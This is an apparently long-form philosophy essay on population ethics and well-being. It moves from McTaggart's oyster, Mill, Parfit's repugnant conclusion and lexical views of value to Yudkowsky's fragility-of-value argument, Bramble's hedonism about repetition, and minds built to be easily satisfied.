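In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared two lives. One lasts a million years and is full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. The other belongs to an oyster-like creature that is barely conscious, feels slightly more pleasure than pain, and can't love anyone. McTaggart thought the oyster would have the better life if it lived long enough. Suppose a year of the rich life is worth 1,000 units and a year of the oyster's is worth 1. The rich life is worth a billion units in total, so the oyster overtakes it after a billion years, and after a million billion years its life is a million times as good. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) notes that McTaggart expected people to find this repugnant, as many do.

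The philosopher Roger Crisp asks you to imagine that you are a soul waiting to be born. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77 and had great success, or the life of an oyster with only the simplest pleasures. You choose Haydn. The angel then says that the oyster can live for as long as you like, even millions of years.

A hedonist who cares only about the quantity of pleasure must favor the oyster in both cases. A preference account can support either choice. Most of us would rather be Haydn, so his life would give us what we want. But an oyster wants only its present mouthful and always gets it, so if satisfied wants add up, it will eventually have had more of them than Haydn did.

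Crisp, who is sympathetic to hedonism, suggests that the oyster's life keeps getting more enjoyable but may never become as enjoyable as Haydn's. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, objects that pleasure depends on how a moment feels. If each day feels the same to the oyster, each day contains the same amount of pleasure, and the total grows without limit. This objection seems correct, so anyone who still prefers Haydn's life has to explain why the larger total doesn't make the oyster's life better.

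### Where McTaggart may have gone wrong

Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, considers several explanations. One is that the oyster's good days never add up, because it has no idea of itself as lasting from one day to the next. But then a thousand years of mild pain would be no worse for an oyster than a day of it, which is hard to believe. Another is that the oyster's pleasures gradually lose value, so that the total never passes a certain limit. Nebel doubts this, because the oyster can't get bored or remember what it has felt. Since the second half of its life could be exactly like the first, it is hard to see why the second half should be worth less.

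Kraut's own diagnosis is that goods belong to different orders, and that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. He compares a student who writes a great many C papers with one who writes fewer papers but gets As. The first is still the weaker student, however many papers he writes. (McTaggart could reply that we judge students by their typical work and not by their total output, and that lives may be different.)

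Like the hedonist, Kraut thinks only experience makes a life go well, but he denies that pleasure is the only good thing about experience. If someone could give you the pleasure of hearing a famous orchestra without the sound, you would feel cheated. A listener hears each note in light of what came before and what she expects next, and Kraut thinks this blending of perception, memory and feeling makes a human life better than an oyster's.

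He doesn't think he has to explain why no quantity of mild pleasure can make up for the lack of such experiences. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste and the best things in life are like, and he can see which is superior. This is convincing for an hour of each but less so for millions of years, since nobody has experienced that quantity, and McTaggart's argument depends entirely on the quantity.

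### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the idea in *Utilitarianism*. He held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that those that use our higher faculties, such as the pleasure of poetry, are better in kind than bodily ones. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he thought we should ask people who know and can appreciate both, whose verdict is evidence of which is better but doesn't make it so.

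Many readers take Mill to mean that any amount of a higher pleasure beats any amount of a lower one. Quantity would then matter only as a tiebreaker. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, points out the odd result that if philosophy is a higher pleasure than poetry, the ideal life would give up poetry altogether for slightly more philosophy.

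Saunders thinks Mill usually allows quality and quantity to trade off, as they do with wine. A wine lover may prefer a glass of excellent wine to a bottle of poor wine, but may also prefer a bottle of good wine to a thimbleful of wine that is only slightly better. On this reading, Mill allows that one pleasure may be so superior that no quantity of another could make up for it, but he does not say that every difference in quality is that large.

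Saunders believes this solves the problem of the oyster, but if the two pleasures trade off at any fixed rate, a long enough oyster life still comes out ahead. If an hour of Haydn's pleasure is worth a million hours of the oyster's, the oyster overtakes him after 77 million years. To rule that out, no amount of the oyster's pleasure can be enough to match Haydn's. Mill's text gives limited support for this, because he wrote that the judges would not give up the better pleasure for any amount of the other that "their nature is capable of". Human beings can enjoy only a lifetime's worth of simple pleasure, so the judges' preference is little evidence about a creature that lives for ever.

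### Pleasure and the rest of experience

G. E. Moore argued that Mill was no longer a hedonist, because anyone who ranks pleasures by quality must value something other than pleasure. Van der Deijl largely agrees, and recommends giving up hedonism while keeping the idea that only experience can make a life go better or worse. His view is a form of pluralistic experientialism, which holds that several qualities of experience are good for us. He lists novelty, compassion, self-understanding and aesthetic value, and leaves the list open. Someone who watches Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* instead of a cheerful comedy gives up some pleasure for something beautiful and moving, and may be better off.

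On van der Deijl's account, the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well a life goes until it reaches a certain level. Above that level, the other qualities matter more and more, provided the person gets at least some pleasure from the experience. This fits the fact that people in great pain have more urgent worries than a lack of novelty. It also means that the oyster can reach the level that pleasure alone allows but can't rise above it, while Haydn, with his music and his friends, can.

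The argument depends on the limit on pleasure. Suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure, and we add 9,000 for beauty, novelty and friendship. An oyster that gains one unit a year will overtake him after 10,000 years unless something stops its total from growing. Van der Deijl asks hedonists why the oyster's later pleasures should count for less than its earlier ones, but he faces a similar question about his own limit. If he answers that the later pleasures bring nothing new, then the oyster's life is limited by its sameness rather than its simplicity, and a composer who relived one wonderful evening forever would reach a limit too.

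A limit on how much value pleasure can give one individual does not limit the total value it can give a population. If each oyster can reach a value of 100, ten trillion oysters can have a total value of 1,000 trillion.

### Muzak and potatoes

The repugnant conclusion, which follows from the total view, is the counterpart of McTaggart's thesis for populations. Derek Parfit started with a world of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. Suppose ten billion such lives are worth 100 each and a life barely worth living is worth 1. On the total view, a population of more than a trillion people with lives barely worth living is then better.

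A life can be barely worth living because its great joys only just make up for its great miseries, or because little happens in it. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) asks us to imagine uneventful lives, in which people never suffer but have only Muzak (the bland recorded music once common in lifts and shops) and potatoes. He compares a vast population of such people to a vast heap of bottles that contain one drop of milk each, which might together hold the greatest mass of milk.

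Parfit also imagined choosing between the Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of life of the highest quality, and the Drab Eternity, an endless life of Muzak and potatoes. He preferred the Century. Each day of the Drab Eternity would have some value for him, but he claimed that no amount of that value could be as good as the Century.

Parfit thought that people dislike the larger world for two reasons. One is that each life is barely worth living. The other is that the world has lost most of the best things in life, by which he meant the best creative work, aesthetic experiences and relationships. Suppose instead that the larger world keeps these things, but each person has one of the best experiences exactly once and only Muzak and potatoes for the rest of their life. Parfit still found it hard to believe that this world was better than the smaller one, but he found the idea less repugnant.

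The second reason led him to a view he called perfectionism. He proposed that a change can be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects. For example, perhaps no number of extra or improved lives could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion instead. They suspect that we underrate lives barely worth living, and that even affluent Westerners may have such lives. Nebel replies that this makes the corresponding conclusion about bad lives harder to accept. On the total view, enough lives just short of worth living are worse than billions of lives of torture. If affluent lives are only barely worth living, then enough lives slightly worse than those could be worse than the torture.

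### From Mozart to Muzak in ninety steps

Parfit saw a serious problem with his own proposal. Mozart and Muzak seem to belong to different categories, but a fairly smooth series of music connects them. Haydn isn't as good as Mozart but is still very good, other composers are not far below Haydn, and so on down to Muzak.

Imagine a world of ten billion people with superb performances of Mozart and lives worth 100 each, and a second world of 20 billion people whose lives are worth 95 each because the best music they have is Haydn. Anyone who thinks that extra good lives make a world better will probably prefer the second world. A third world has 40 billion people with lives worth about 90 and a composer slightly below Haydn. If we keep doubling the population and lowering the quality of life by 5 per cent, each life is worth about 10 after 45 steps and about 1 after 90. By then the music is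 Muzak, and there are roughly 12 trillion trillion trillion people to hear it. If each world is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (a world that beats a second one also beats any world that the second one beats), the Muzak world is the best of them all.

No civilisation could feed so many people. Parfit replies that the comparison tests a principle, and that a principle that ranks the Muzak world highest doesn't become more plausible just because we can't build that world.

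Making the steps smaller makes each one harder to reject. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes a series in which each population has 99.9 per cent of the quality of the one before and 100 times as many people. The post labels the worlds from A to Z, but those 25 steps lower the quality by only about 2.5 per cent. It takes about 4,600 steps to reach a hundredth of the original quality.

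A defender of Mozart can object that these figures beg the question by putting Mozart and Muzak on one numerical scale. On such a scale, enough Muzak must outweigh Mozart, because any positive number, however small, exceeds any other if we multiply it enough times. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* gives a version of the argument without this assumption. It starts with a wonderful life and makes tiny changes that we can describe without saying how much they matter, such as removing one second of beautiful music or adding one second of pain. Enough of these changes lead to a life barely worth living.

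The defender says that some number of wonderful lives is at least not worse than any number of Muzak lives. Suppose that at every step down the series, enough of the slightly worse lives would be better than any given number of the lives before them. Then enough Muzak lives would be better than any given number of wonderful lives, which the defender denies. So the supposition must be false for at least one step. Call the life before that step K and the life after it L, and suppose that L has one second less of beautiful music. Some number of K lives is then not worse than any number of L lives.

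The result becomes stronger if we also assume separability, the principle that people whom a change doesn't affect should make no difference to whether it is an improvement. When we decide whether to add someone to the world today, for instance, we needn't find out how many people lived in ancient Persia. Suppose that one K life is worse than a million L lives. By separability, we can replace each K life in a group with a million L lives, and each replacement is an improvement. Any number of K lives is therefore worse than a million times as many L lives. But we have just seen that some number of K lives is not worse than any number of L lives, however large. So even a single K life is not worse than any number of L lives, although the two kinds of life differ by one second of music. Jensen (2007) reaches a similar result in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*: where value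 is additive, if enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, then any amount of the higher good is.

### What a defender of Mozart has to accept

One option is to accept a sharp break between important goods and trivial ones. Philosophers call such views non-Archimedean, and they can model them by giving each life two numbers, one for each kind of good. To compare populations, we add up the important goods first and compare the trivial ones only if those totals are equal. A single life at (1, 0) then ranks above a trillion lives at (0, 50). This avoids the repugnant conclusion while keeping transitivity and separability.

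The model is consistent, but its defenders must specify where the break in value occurs. Nebel suggests that a life might count as good in the important way only if it is meaningful enough, or if it combines several things, such as close relationships, accomplishment and the appreciation of great beauty. For music, they might distinguish following a fugue from just hearing pleasant sounds. These seem different in kind, but people learn to follow fugues gradually, so at some point one more second of attention would have to be worth more than any number of lives without it.

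Another option is that the worlds near the break are not precisely comparable. Ten people who each live for 20 ecstatic years seem neither better nor worse off than ten who each live for 80 comfortable years. The two groups don't seem exactly equally well off either, because an 81st comfortable year wouldn't make the second group clearly better off. Perhaps K lives and a large number of L lives compare in the same way.

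However, this imprecision is unusual. Thornley describes a choice between a job with a 40-hour week and one with a week a minute shorter. A small pay rise might make the job with the longer week hard to compare with the other, but a large enough rise would make it better. With K and L, adding people can turn a worse world into an incomparable one but never into a better one, even though the lives are almost identical.

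The Practical Ethics post considers whether vagueness might explain how the steps lead to a false conclusion. Plucking one hair doesn't clearly make anyone bald, and perhaps "this world is better than the last" is only 99 per cent true at many of the steps. Thousands of slightly doubtful steps could then lead to a conclusion that is not true at all. This is more appealing than a sharp break, but each comparison still looks completely true on its own. The post leaves open whether calling a comparison 99 per cent true is much better than calling it false.

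The defender could instead give up one of the principles behind the argument. A few philosophers reject transitivity, which would allow each world to be better than the one before it even though the final world is worse than the first. Others reject separability, which is incompatible with the view that a life's contribution depends on how different it is from other lives.

One can also deny that every good life makes the world better. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* discusses views on which a life improves the world only if it is above some critical level. If that level is 10, a Muzak life worth 1 counts as minus 9, and no number of such lives is better than the Mozart world. But a life of agony worth minus 100 counts as minus 110, so it is worse to add 13 contented people with Muzak and potatoes, who together count as minus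 117, than to add one person in agony. The defender of Mozart wanted to say that Muzak lives are less good than the best lives, but on this view adding them makes the world worse.

### Mozart and suffering

Baker (2024) raises a different objection in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*. Suppose that a large enough audience for Mozart is better than any number of Muzak lives. Enough Muzak lives can presumably make up for any given number of lives that are only just bad, such as a life containing nothing but a slight headache. The Mozart audience can therefore make up for any number of headache lives. If enough headache lives are worse than any given number of lives of agony, the same audience can make up for any number of lives of agony. Baker regards this conclusion as absurd.

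People who think that no amount of Muzak equals Mozart can avoid the objection by denying that headaches ever add up to agony, and many of them will find this natural. But they would then need another sharp break or imprecise region between headaches and agony, which Baker finds even less plausible than one among good lives. He also argues that a weaker form of the objection remains. Parfit avoided the problem by stipulating that the worlds he was comparing contained no great suffering, and said that we should reject any view that ranks the relief of such suffering wholly below the best things in life.

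Thornley replies on the defender's behalf that the total view has a sharp break too. If we add pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose joys only just outweigh its miseries, at some point the life stops being good. One life just before that point is better than any number of lives just after it, although they differ by only a second of pain. Baker answers a similar argument about bad lives by pointing out that the break there falls between what is bad and what is not. The same reply works here. Mozart and Muzak are both good, whereas Thornley's break falls between lives that are good and lives that are not, and it is not surprising that something good is better than any quantity of something that isn't.

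Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every candidate rule for ranking populations implies some version of a repugnant conclusion. If they are right, ranking Mozart above any amount of Muzak can have implications that are hard to accept without being refuted by them, because rival views have similar implications. But defenders of that ranking can't treat the superiority of great music as an obvious fact that rules out hedonism.

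### A galaxy of Mozart lovers

Even if the defender accepts these implications, great music may not be better than hedonium, because the examples involve faint pleasures and hedonium might be intensely blissful. People who reject the oyster's life may do so because its pleasure is faint. Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who spends his life enjoying obscene pleasures in a pigsty, involves stronger pleasure, but disgust probably affects how people judge it. A hedonist can accept that Mozart is better than any amount of Muzak but suggest that engineered bliss would be better still.

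If bliss without understanding does count as a lower good, the ranking of futures reverses. On the figures used earlier for hedonium, the total view ranked a million simple minds above 20,000 listeners who could follow a fugue. A lexical view ranks the listeners higher, even if the simple minds had a billion times as much pleasure.

But the two-number model allows 20,000 copies of the same listener hearing the same fugue, because the higher goods add up just as pleasure does on the total view, and a copy has as much of them as the original. The model would leave out an equally good piece of music that took 51 units of energy to hear instead of 50. Kraut's view wouldn't even require real instruments, since he thinks someone who only seems to hear Bach's music for solo violin loses nothing of value.

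Parfit's perfectionism requires a little more. He was concerned that the best kinds of experience might disappear, and his examples include Haydn, Venice and Verona as well as Mozart. A future that repeated one Mozart performance for ever would have lost the others. But a civilisation could prevent that by keeping one listener for each great work and one visitor for each beautiful city. If there were 10,000 such works and cities, and each person used 50 units of energy, this would take 500,000 units, a negligible amount for a civilisation with a galaxy's resources. It could use the rest on copies of whichever listener needed the least energy.

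## One perfect moment repeated without end

A civilisation could fill space with copies of one listener who each hear the fugue once, or a single mind could have the same experience again and again. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost every human value except a dislike of repetition. It designs the best experience it can and uses everything within its reach to replay it until the end of time.

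The experience needn't be simple. Suppose it is an evening in a garden when the maples have just come into leaf and a woman's sister sings to her. Yudkowsky thought a future that repeated such an evening forever would be worth almost nothing. A hedonist would have no objection to that future if nothing could be more pleasant, and on a preference account it is also excellent, since the mind gets exactly what it wants.

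### How losing one value could ruin the rest

His argument starts from the complexity of value. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* illustrates this thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, and adventure and novelty. None of these seems to be just a form of another.

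Complicated values can favour a simple future, because having many values isn't the same as valuing complexity. One contributor to LessWrong imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one stronger wish, to fill the universe with orgasmium. Nobody would notice anything odd about him until he had the power to do it. Humans might be a little like this, because a friendship doesn't get much better with a galaxy's worth of energy, while the quantity of pleasure can keep growing. People with many values could then satisfy most of them with few resources and fill the rest of the universe with orgasmium.

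The next claim is that value is fragile, so losing one part can destroy nearly all of it. The wiki compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. But some values are more like the notes of a tune, which is still recognisable with one note in ten wrong. A future without "good reputation", which is also on Frankena's list, might still be splendid. Yudkowsky accepts this and claims only that losing certain values, such as consciousness or the dislike of repetition, would by itself destroy nearly all of the future's value.

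Finally, a powerful mind will give up whatever its goal leaves out. Suppose the evening in the garden scores 100 on everything the mind cares about, and a thousand other evenings each score 99.9. Most people would give up a tenth of a point for variety. The mind's goal doesn't include variety, so it never chooses the other evenings, even though a future made entirely of them would score only a thousandth less.

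This mind may lack more than one value. If it still wants to discover things, a replay won't satisfy it, because it discovers nothing the second time. The same is true if it wants to raise a child or finish a symphony. A mind with all our other values intact might therefore never start the loop. Yudkowsky could answer that novelty is an ingredient of many human values, so removing it damages several at once. That is plausible, but the omission would then be much larger than one digit in ten.

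He could also suppose that the mind wants only the feeling of discovery, not actual discovery. Another of his examples is a mind that feels it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. It also has a constant, mistaken sense of incredible novelty. Such a mind would be content to loop, but it lacks both contact with reality and a dislike of repetition.

### Why breathing isn't boring

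Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* places boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the three most important human qualities. He uses the word to mean a desire for novelty for its own sake, not just the feeling of tedium.

We want variety in some activities but not in others. Nobody wants to tire of breathing, although it is the same motion for eighty years. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever should bore us, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky explains this by sorting activities into tiers. At the bottom are activities like breathing and cell division, which make everything else possible but have so few variations that we can't avoid repeating them. At the top are activities like thinking, which stays the same in outline while the thoughts themselves vary immensely. He believes we should look for novelty in between, where an activity can still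 teach us something our earlier insights don't cover.

He uses the example of a conscious chess computer to show how looking at the wrong level can mislead. Every game seems new to the computer until it gains access to its own program and sees the same routine evaluating every position, though its games are as varied as before. Any life looks repetitive if described generally enough, so the objection to the loop must be that it repeats at a level where change matters.

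Some readers proposed the simpler explanation that breathing doesn't bore us because we do it unconsciously, or only as a means to other things. This also explains why the routine parts of thinking don't bore us. The evening in the garden is conscious and an end in itself, so on either explanation it can become boring.

Others doubted that people want novelty in Yudkowsky's sense. One pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car or a new partner for status, not for what they might learn. Another mentioned people who have played Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it. Someone replied that even these lives change a lot from year to year, and would be unbearable if they were nearly as repetitive as a video game. Both sides could be right, since a loop of one perfect moment is far more repetitive than a weekly game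 of bowling. But another commenter suggested that some boredom has little to do with learning. Strawberries every six months may never be quite as good as the first ones, but they don't obviously keep getting worse. Someone whose appetites recover like this could be content with a long cycle of favourite days.

### Whether any capable mind would explore

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent mind would explore, because a mind that never explores will miss something better. But he doesn't think it would explore the way bored people do, so it would not necessarily break out of the loop.

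Suppose the mind has a million hours left and its best experience is worth 100 units an hour. An hour of searching means giving up 100 units for a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an improvement that makes every later hour worth one unit more. The expected gain is about 1,000 units, so the mind should search. Once it has made the easy discoveries, the chance might fall to one in 100,000. The expected gain is then only 10 units, so the mind should stop searching and enjoy what it has found, though a human being would get restless at that point.

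Exploration and repetition can also happen at the same time. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all spend their lives on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game yet discovered, while unconscious machines search for a better one. If the outside world kept changing, machines could monitor that too. So the usefulness of exploring gives the mind a reason to have machines explore, but no reason to vary its own experience. Evolution may have given us boredom because exploring helped our ancestors survive, but we now want new things even when they are useless to us.

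### How fragile, and for whom

Katja Grace, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has questioned how complex and fragile value is. She notes that the standard examples leave out a whole value, as a person describing a face might forget the nostrils. But a machine that had learned from photographs would probably produce something very like a face.

For boredom, this is partly reassuring. A system that learned from human behaviour would see people change the record and go home from parties, so it is unlikely to miss boredom altogether. Underestimating how often people want a change would do little harm. But the system might also be slightly wrong about what counts as a change. *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who are satisfied when the pixels are a different shade. Their civilisation would look endlessly repetitive to us. A small mistake of this kind could give the woman the same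 evening for ever, with only the colour of the leaves changing slightly each time.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objected that people on both sides of this debate argue about whether value is fragile without saying how strongly anyone is pursuing the mistaken goal. Fragility is how much worse the outcome gets when the goal changes a little, and this depends on the process that turns goals into outcomes. The loop requires a mind that insists on the very best. If the mind instead accepts any of a thousand evenings as good enough and picks one at random each night, there are 10³⁰ ways to fill ten nights. Only a thousand of those repeat the same evening throughout, so the mind would almost never produce a loop. But it would produce a random sequence in which no evening leads to the next, which isn't what people who value novelty usually want.

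In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the worry to differences between people. Two sets of values can agree about familiar choices and still disagree about extreme ones. The evenings that someone finds most pleasant in ordinary life may also be among the most varied and beautiful, but the most pleasant evening that anyone could engineer may be neither. Carlsmith imagines hedonists who split over slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, which he calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. Each group sees the other's universe as a waste. Even reading a book or falling in love may slightly change a person's values.

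Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, given complete power, would create something far better than a future full of paperclips. But he has friends who endorse repeating the best experience forever. If they would still endorse this on reflection, Yudkowsky has to say that their values would destroy nearly everything of worth. That makes it awkward to defend novelty by appealing to what humans value, because some humans don't value it.

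A hedonist can go further and accept that almost everyone wants novelty. The LessWrong wiki allows that only some of what people value may matter morally, and that this part could be simple. So the fragility argument explains well how a future of one repeated moment might come about and why most people would regret it, but it doesn't establish whether they would be right to.

### The case for removing boredom

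*Utopic Nightmares*, a LessWrong post, argues that a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be right to edit boredom out of its members, or let them choose when to feel it. Boredom is useful while there is progress to be made, but new discoveries may eventually add too little to make up for the pleasure people forgo by staying restless. The post compares the change to things people already do, such as leaving a community that keeps them angry. It answers the objection that unpredictability makes life exciting by saying that engineers could change that too.

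One critic replied with a toy model. Let *V* be the number of future states that an agent can reach, and let what it feels at each moment be

*R = ΔV + c*,

where *ΔV* is the latest change in *V* and *c* is a constant. When *V* stops growing, the agent feels only *c*. In humans *c* seems to be negative, which is why standing still is unpleasant. An engineer could make *c* positive, and the agent would feel good for ever without being able to do anything it couldn't do before. The critic concludes that removing boredom would improve our feelings and not our wellbeing. A hedonist will say that *R* was always what mattered and that *V* was a way of getting it. The model shows clearly where they disagree, but it gives neither of them a reason to change sides.

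Another commenter would regard a life that no longer grew as equivalent to death, and would refuse a device that supplied the thrill of discovery even if there were nothing left to discover. Most people are less committed to novelty than that. *Book Review* treats safe and permanent bliss as the worst that could happen to people in a perfect world, a fallback if they can't think of anything else to do, which implies that they would still prefer other things to the loop.

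Removing the feeling of boredom also needn't remove the preference for variety, just as a man who never got hungry could still want to try Georgian food. If most people who could no longer feel bored kept choosing new things, this would be good evidence that they wanted novelty for its own sake. If they each chose to repeat one evening instead, it would suggest that they had mainly wanted variety to avoid tedium, unless removing their boredom had also changed their values.

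### The thousandth evening

Suppose that at the end of her evening in the garden, the woman's brain returns to the state it was in at the beginning. She does not remember earlier evenings and cannot get bored. Her sister's voice surprises her every time. Is it bad for her that she has lived the same evening before?

It is hard to find a moment at which the repetition is bad for her. She enjoys the thousandth evening as much as the first and couldn't tell which one she was having. If novelty is a quality of experience, she has that too, because the song always feels new. A theory such as van der Deijl's, which counts novelty as well as pleasure among the things that make experience good, would imply that she is missing something only if it required experiences to be new and not just feel new.

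One can reply that what matters is how her life goes as a whole, and that a life that repeats one evening a thousand times has very little in it. Bramble (2016) develops this reply in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* without giving up hedonism. He distinguishes how well off someone is at a moment from how well her whole life goes, and holds that only the second matters in itself.

Bramble is a hedonist because he thinks nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting what her experience is like. If fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experience, he argues, it could benefit them after they died. But Van Gogh's enormous fame after his death didn't make his life any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that only pleasures and pains matter to how well a life goes. He also claims that a pleasure that brings nothing qualitatively new into a life adds nothing,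 in itself, to how well that life goes. This is compatible with his hedonism, which doesn't imply that the value of pleasures and pains is simply their quantity.

This lets him explain why Porky, the man in the pigsty, isn't well off however long he lives. Porky's pleasures quickly become more of the same. When Chris Heathwood suggested giving Porky new farms, other animals and drugs, Bramble answered that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same few pleasures. The pleasures of love, learning and art vary much more. Each friend is different, and enjoying Hitchcock's *Vertigo* is very unlike enjoying Kubrick's *2001*.

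Bramble considers the obvious counterexamples. Mary enjoys her coffee every morning, and a man passing a gardenia, his favourite flower, breathes in the scent and is glad to be alive. These pleasures don't seem worthless just because they have happened before. Bramble replies that many of them aren't exact repetitions, since the coffee may come with a new conversation. Exact repetitions can still be useful, because they relax people and keep them going until something new turns up.

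Neither reply applies to the woman in the loop, because her evenings are exactly alike and lead to nothing except the next one. On Bramble's theory, the first evening makes her life better and the rest add nothing. For her own good, a trillion years of the loop are no better than one evening followed by a painless death. Yudkowsky would welcome this conclusion, even though Bramble is a hedonist.

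### Repeated pain

The trouble is that Bramble's theory treats pain in the same way, without counting how often it occurs. He holds that one life is better than another in some respect if and only if the first contains a kind of pleasure that the second lacks or has only to a lower degree, or the second contains a kind of pain that the first lacks or has only to a lower degree.

Now suppose that the loop contains an hour of agony, which the woman forgets each time it ends. The formula implies that a million such hours are no worse for her than one. Few people would accept this. If she could speak to us during the thousandth hour, she would beg us to stop it, and she would not be comforted to hear that her life already contained this kind of pain.

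A defender could let repetitions count for less instead of nothing. Suppose the second occurrence of an experience counts for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on. A million evenings in the garden would then be worth about as much as 14 at full value, which might seem right. But a million hours of agony would be only about as bad as 14, which seems wrong. The defender could discount only pleasures. Perhaps a repeated pain does matter in a way that a repeated pleasure doesn't, but the defender would need to explain why. The most natural explanation is that the pain is awful while it lasts, whatever else her life contains, and a hedonist can say equally well that the evening is wonderful while it lasts.

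A second difficulty is that the evening's value depends on the woman's past. If she had an identical evening at twenty and has completely forgotten it, this one adds nothing to her life. Someone deciding whether to give her the evening for her own sake would have to know about the earlier one, although it makes no difference to anything she will feel. This is consistent with Bramble's principle, which requires a benefit to affect her experience but allows that some pleasant experiences aren't benefits. But many people accept the principle because they think that whatever is good for her must show up in her experience, and here a valuable evening and a worthless one would feel the same to her.

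It also matters whether she is one person throughout the loop. If erasing everything since the start of the evening left no one who had lived through the earlier ones, each replay might be a new and very short life, in which the pleasure was new. If so, the loop would be worth a trillion evenings instead of one. Her case isn't that extreme, because she keeps the memories she arrived with, but a mind that began and ended with the song would be much harder to classify. A civilisation that accepted Bramble's hedonism and the total view would have good reason to give the evening once to each of many new minds instead of repeating it in an old one. Whether variety across those minds matters is a separate question. Bramble suspects, in a footnote about a person who receives a recording of someone else's entire experience, that two lives exactly alike from the inside might be one.

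The theory therefore implies the conclusion most people want about the pleasant loop, but for a reason they won't accept when the loop is painful. I don't conclude from this that variety within a life has no value.

A more modest view is that every evening is worth having, and that a life with many different evenings is better still. On that view, the loop is a good life but far from the best one available.

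### A changing garden and a growing body of art

Suppose the civilisation responds by letting the garden change. The maples turn red, lose their leaves and grow new ones. But if each year is exactly like the last, the woman has seen all of this after one year, and the loop is now a year long.

The garden lengthens the loop, and a long loop can be much better for her than a short one. On Bramble's theory, a year of 200 distinct, equally valuable pleasures does 200 times as much for her as one of those pleasures alone, although repeating the year adds nothing. She also gains on the modest view.

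The weather could also make each year slightly different, but the number of differences is a poor guide to how much they matter. Leaves fall in a new pattern every autumn, and after a few dozen autumns a new pattern is much like a change in the shade of one pixel. She would gain more from the garden if she worked in it, because she could learn from a failed planting and try something else.

Art seems to offer more. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* argued that mathematics will never run out of problems, since Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms can settle every question, and asked why dance, music and poetry should be any less rich. The author wondered whether an endless supply of problems would be more exciting than finding the next digit of pi. The commenter answered that a fixed procedure can produce every digit of pi, whereas some mathematical problems keep requiring new ideas.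 That distinction is a useful test for art. A machine that changed one note of the same song each evening would be like the procedure for pi, while composers who answer one another, as Haydn and Mozart did, keep needing new ideas.

However, Gödel's theorem doesn't show that music is inexhaustible. An hour of stereo sound at CD quality takes up about 5 billion bits, so there are only finitely many possible recordings of that length. The number of possible recordings has about 1.5 billion digits, and nearly all of the recordings are hiss, but a listener who wanted a new hour of music every day forever would eventually run out. Longer pieces would help only if she could follow them. Any mind of fixed size has finitely many possible states, so in an endless future it must repeat some of them, whatever it listens to.

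If the future is very long but finite, a loop that takes longer than the time available never repeats. The woman needs enough good music to fill that time, and nobody knows how much there is. If she values new kinds of beauty and not just new tunes, the good music could run out much sooner than the recordings do.

She also needs to remember some of it. If her memory were reset every evening, a growing library would still give her a different piece each time, but she would hear each one as a beginner and never notice one composer answering another. Bramble observes that people can come to enjoy a single piece more deeply over months or years, and that great works often reveal new pleasures on a second or third hearing. She might therefore get more variety from hearing the song ten times and remembering it than from hearing ten different songs and forgetting each one.

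A hedonist who accepts Bramble's view of variety has a good reason to include art in the future, but no reason to prefer it to other sources of new pleasures. If engineers could produce a million pleasures, each as unlike the others as *Vertigo* is unlike *2001*, without using a film, a song or a garden, those pleasures would avoid repetition just as well. Anyone who thinks the woman would still be missing something must value beauty or understanding as well as variety.

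## Minds designed to be satisfied

On a preference account, beauty and understanding are good for the woman in the garden because she wants them. But an engineer who can build minds can also choose what those minds want, and the wants that are easiest to satisfy don't involve beauty or understanding.

The standard example, which predates discussion of digital minds, comes from the political philosopher John Rawls (1999). In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagined an intelligent man who makes his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after careful thought and with full awareness of the relevant facts. Rawls would first look for some other explanation, perhaps that the man counts grass to avoid company. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy only this, and nobody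 can change him, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him.

Rawls would have been surprised to meet such a man, because he thought that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy more complex activities more. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will usually prefer chess. He called this the Aristotelian Principle and suggested that natural selection had favoured creatures with this tendency. The principle helps explain why knowledge, friendship and beautiful objects have such a large place in human plans. But natural selection would not have shaped a mind built to order, and Rawls says that his definition of a person's good would stand even if the principle were false.

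### From one lawn to a galaxy

If counting grass is good for this man because he wants to do it, then satisfying other wants should also count, however odd they are, including that of the mind that only wants someone to press a red button. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a wish that there be at least fourteen stars, which takes no resources to satisfy because it is fulfilled as soon as the mind exists. On the total view, the civilisation should build as many such minds as it can, which would produce a tiled future.

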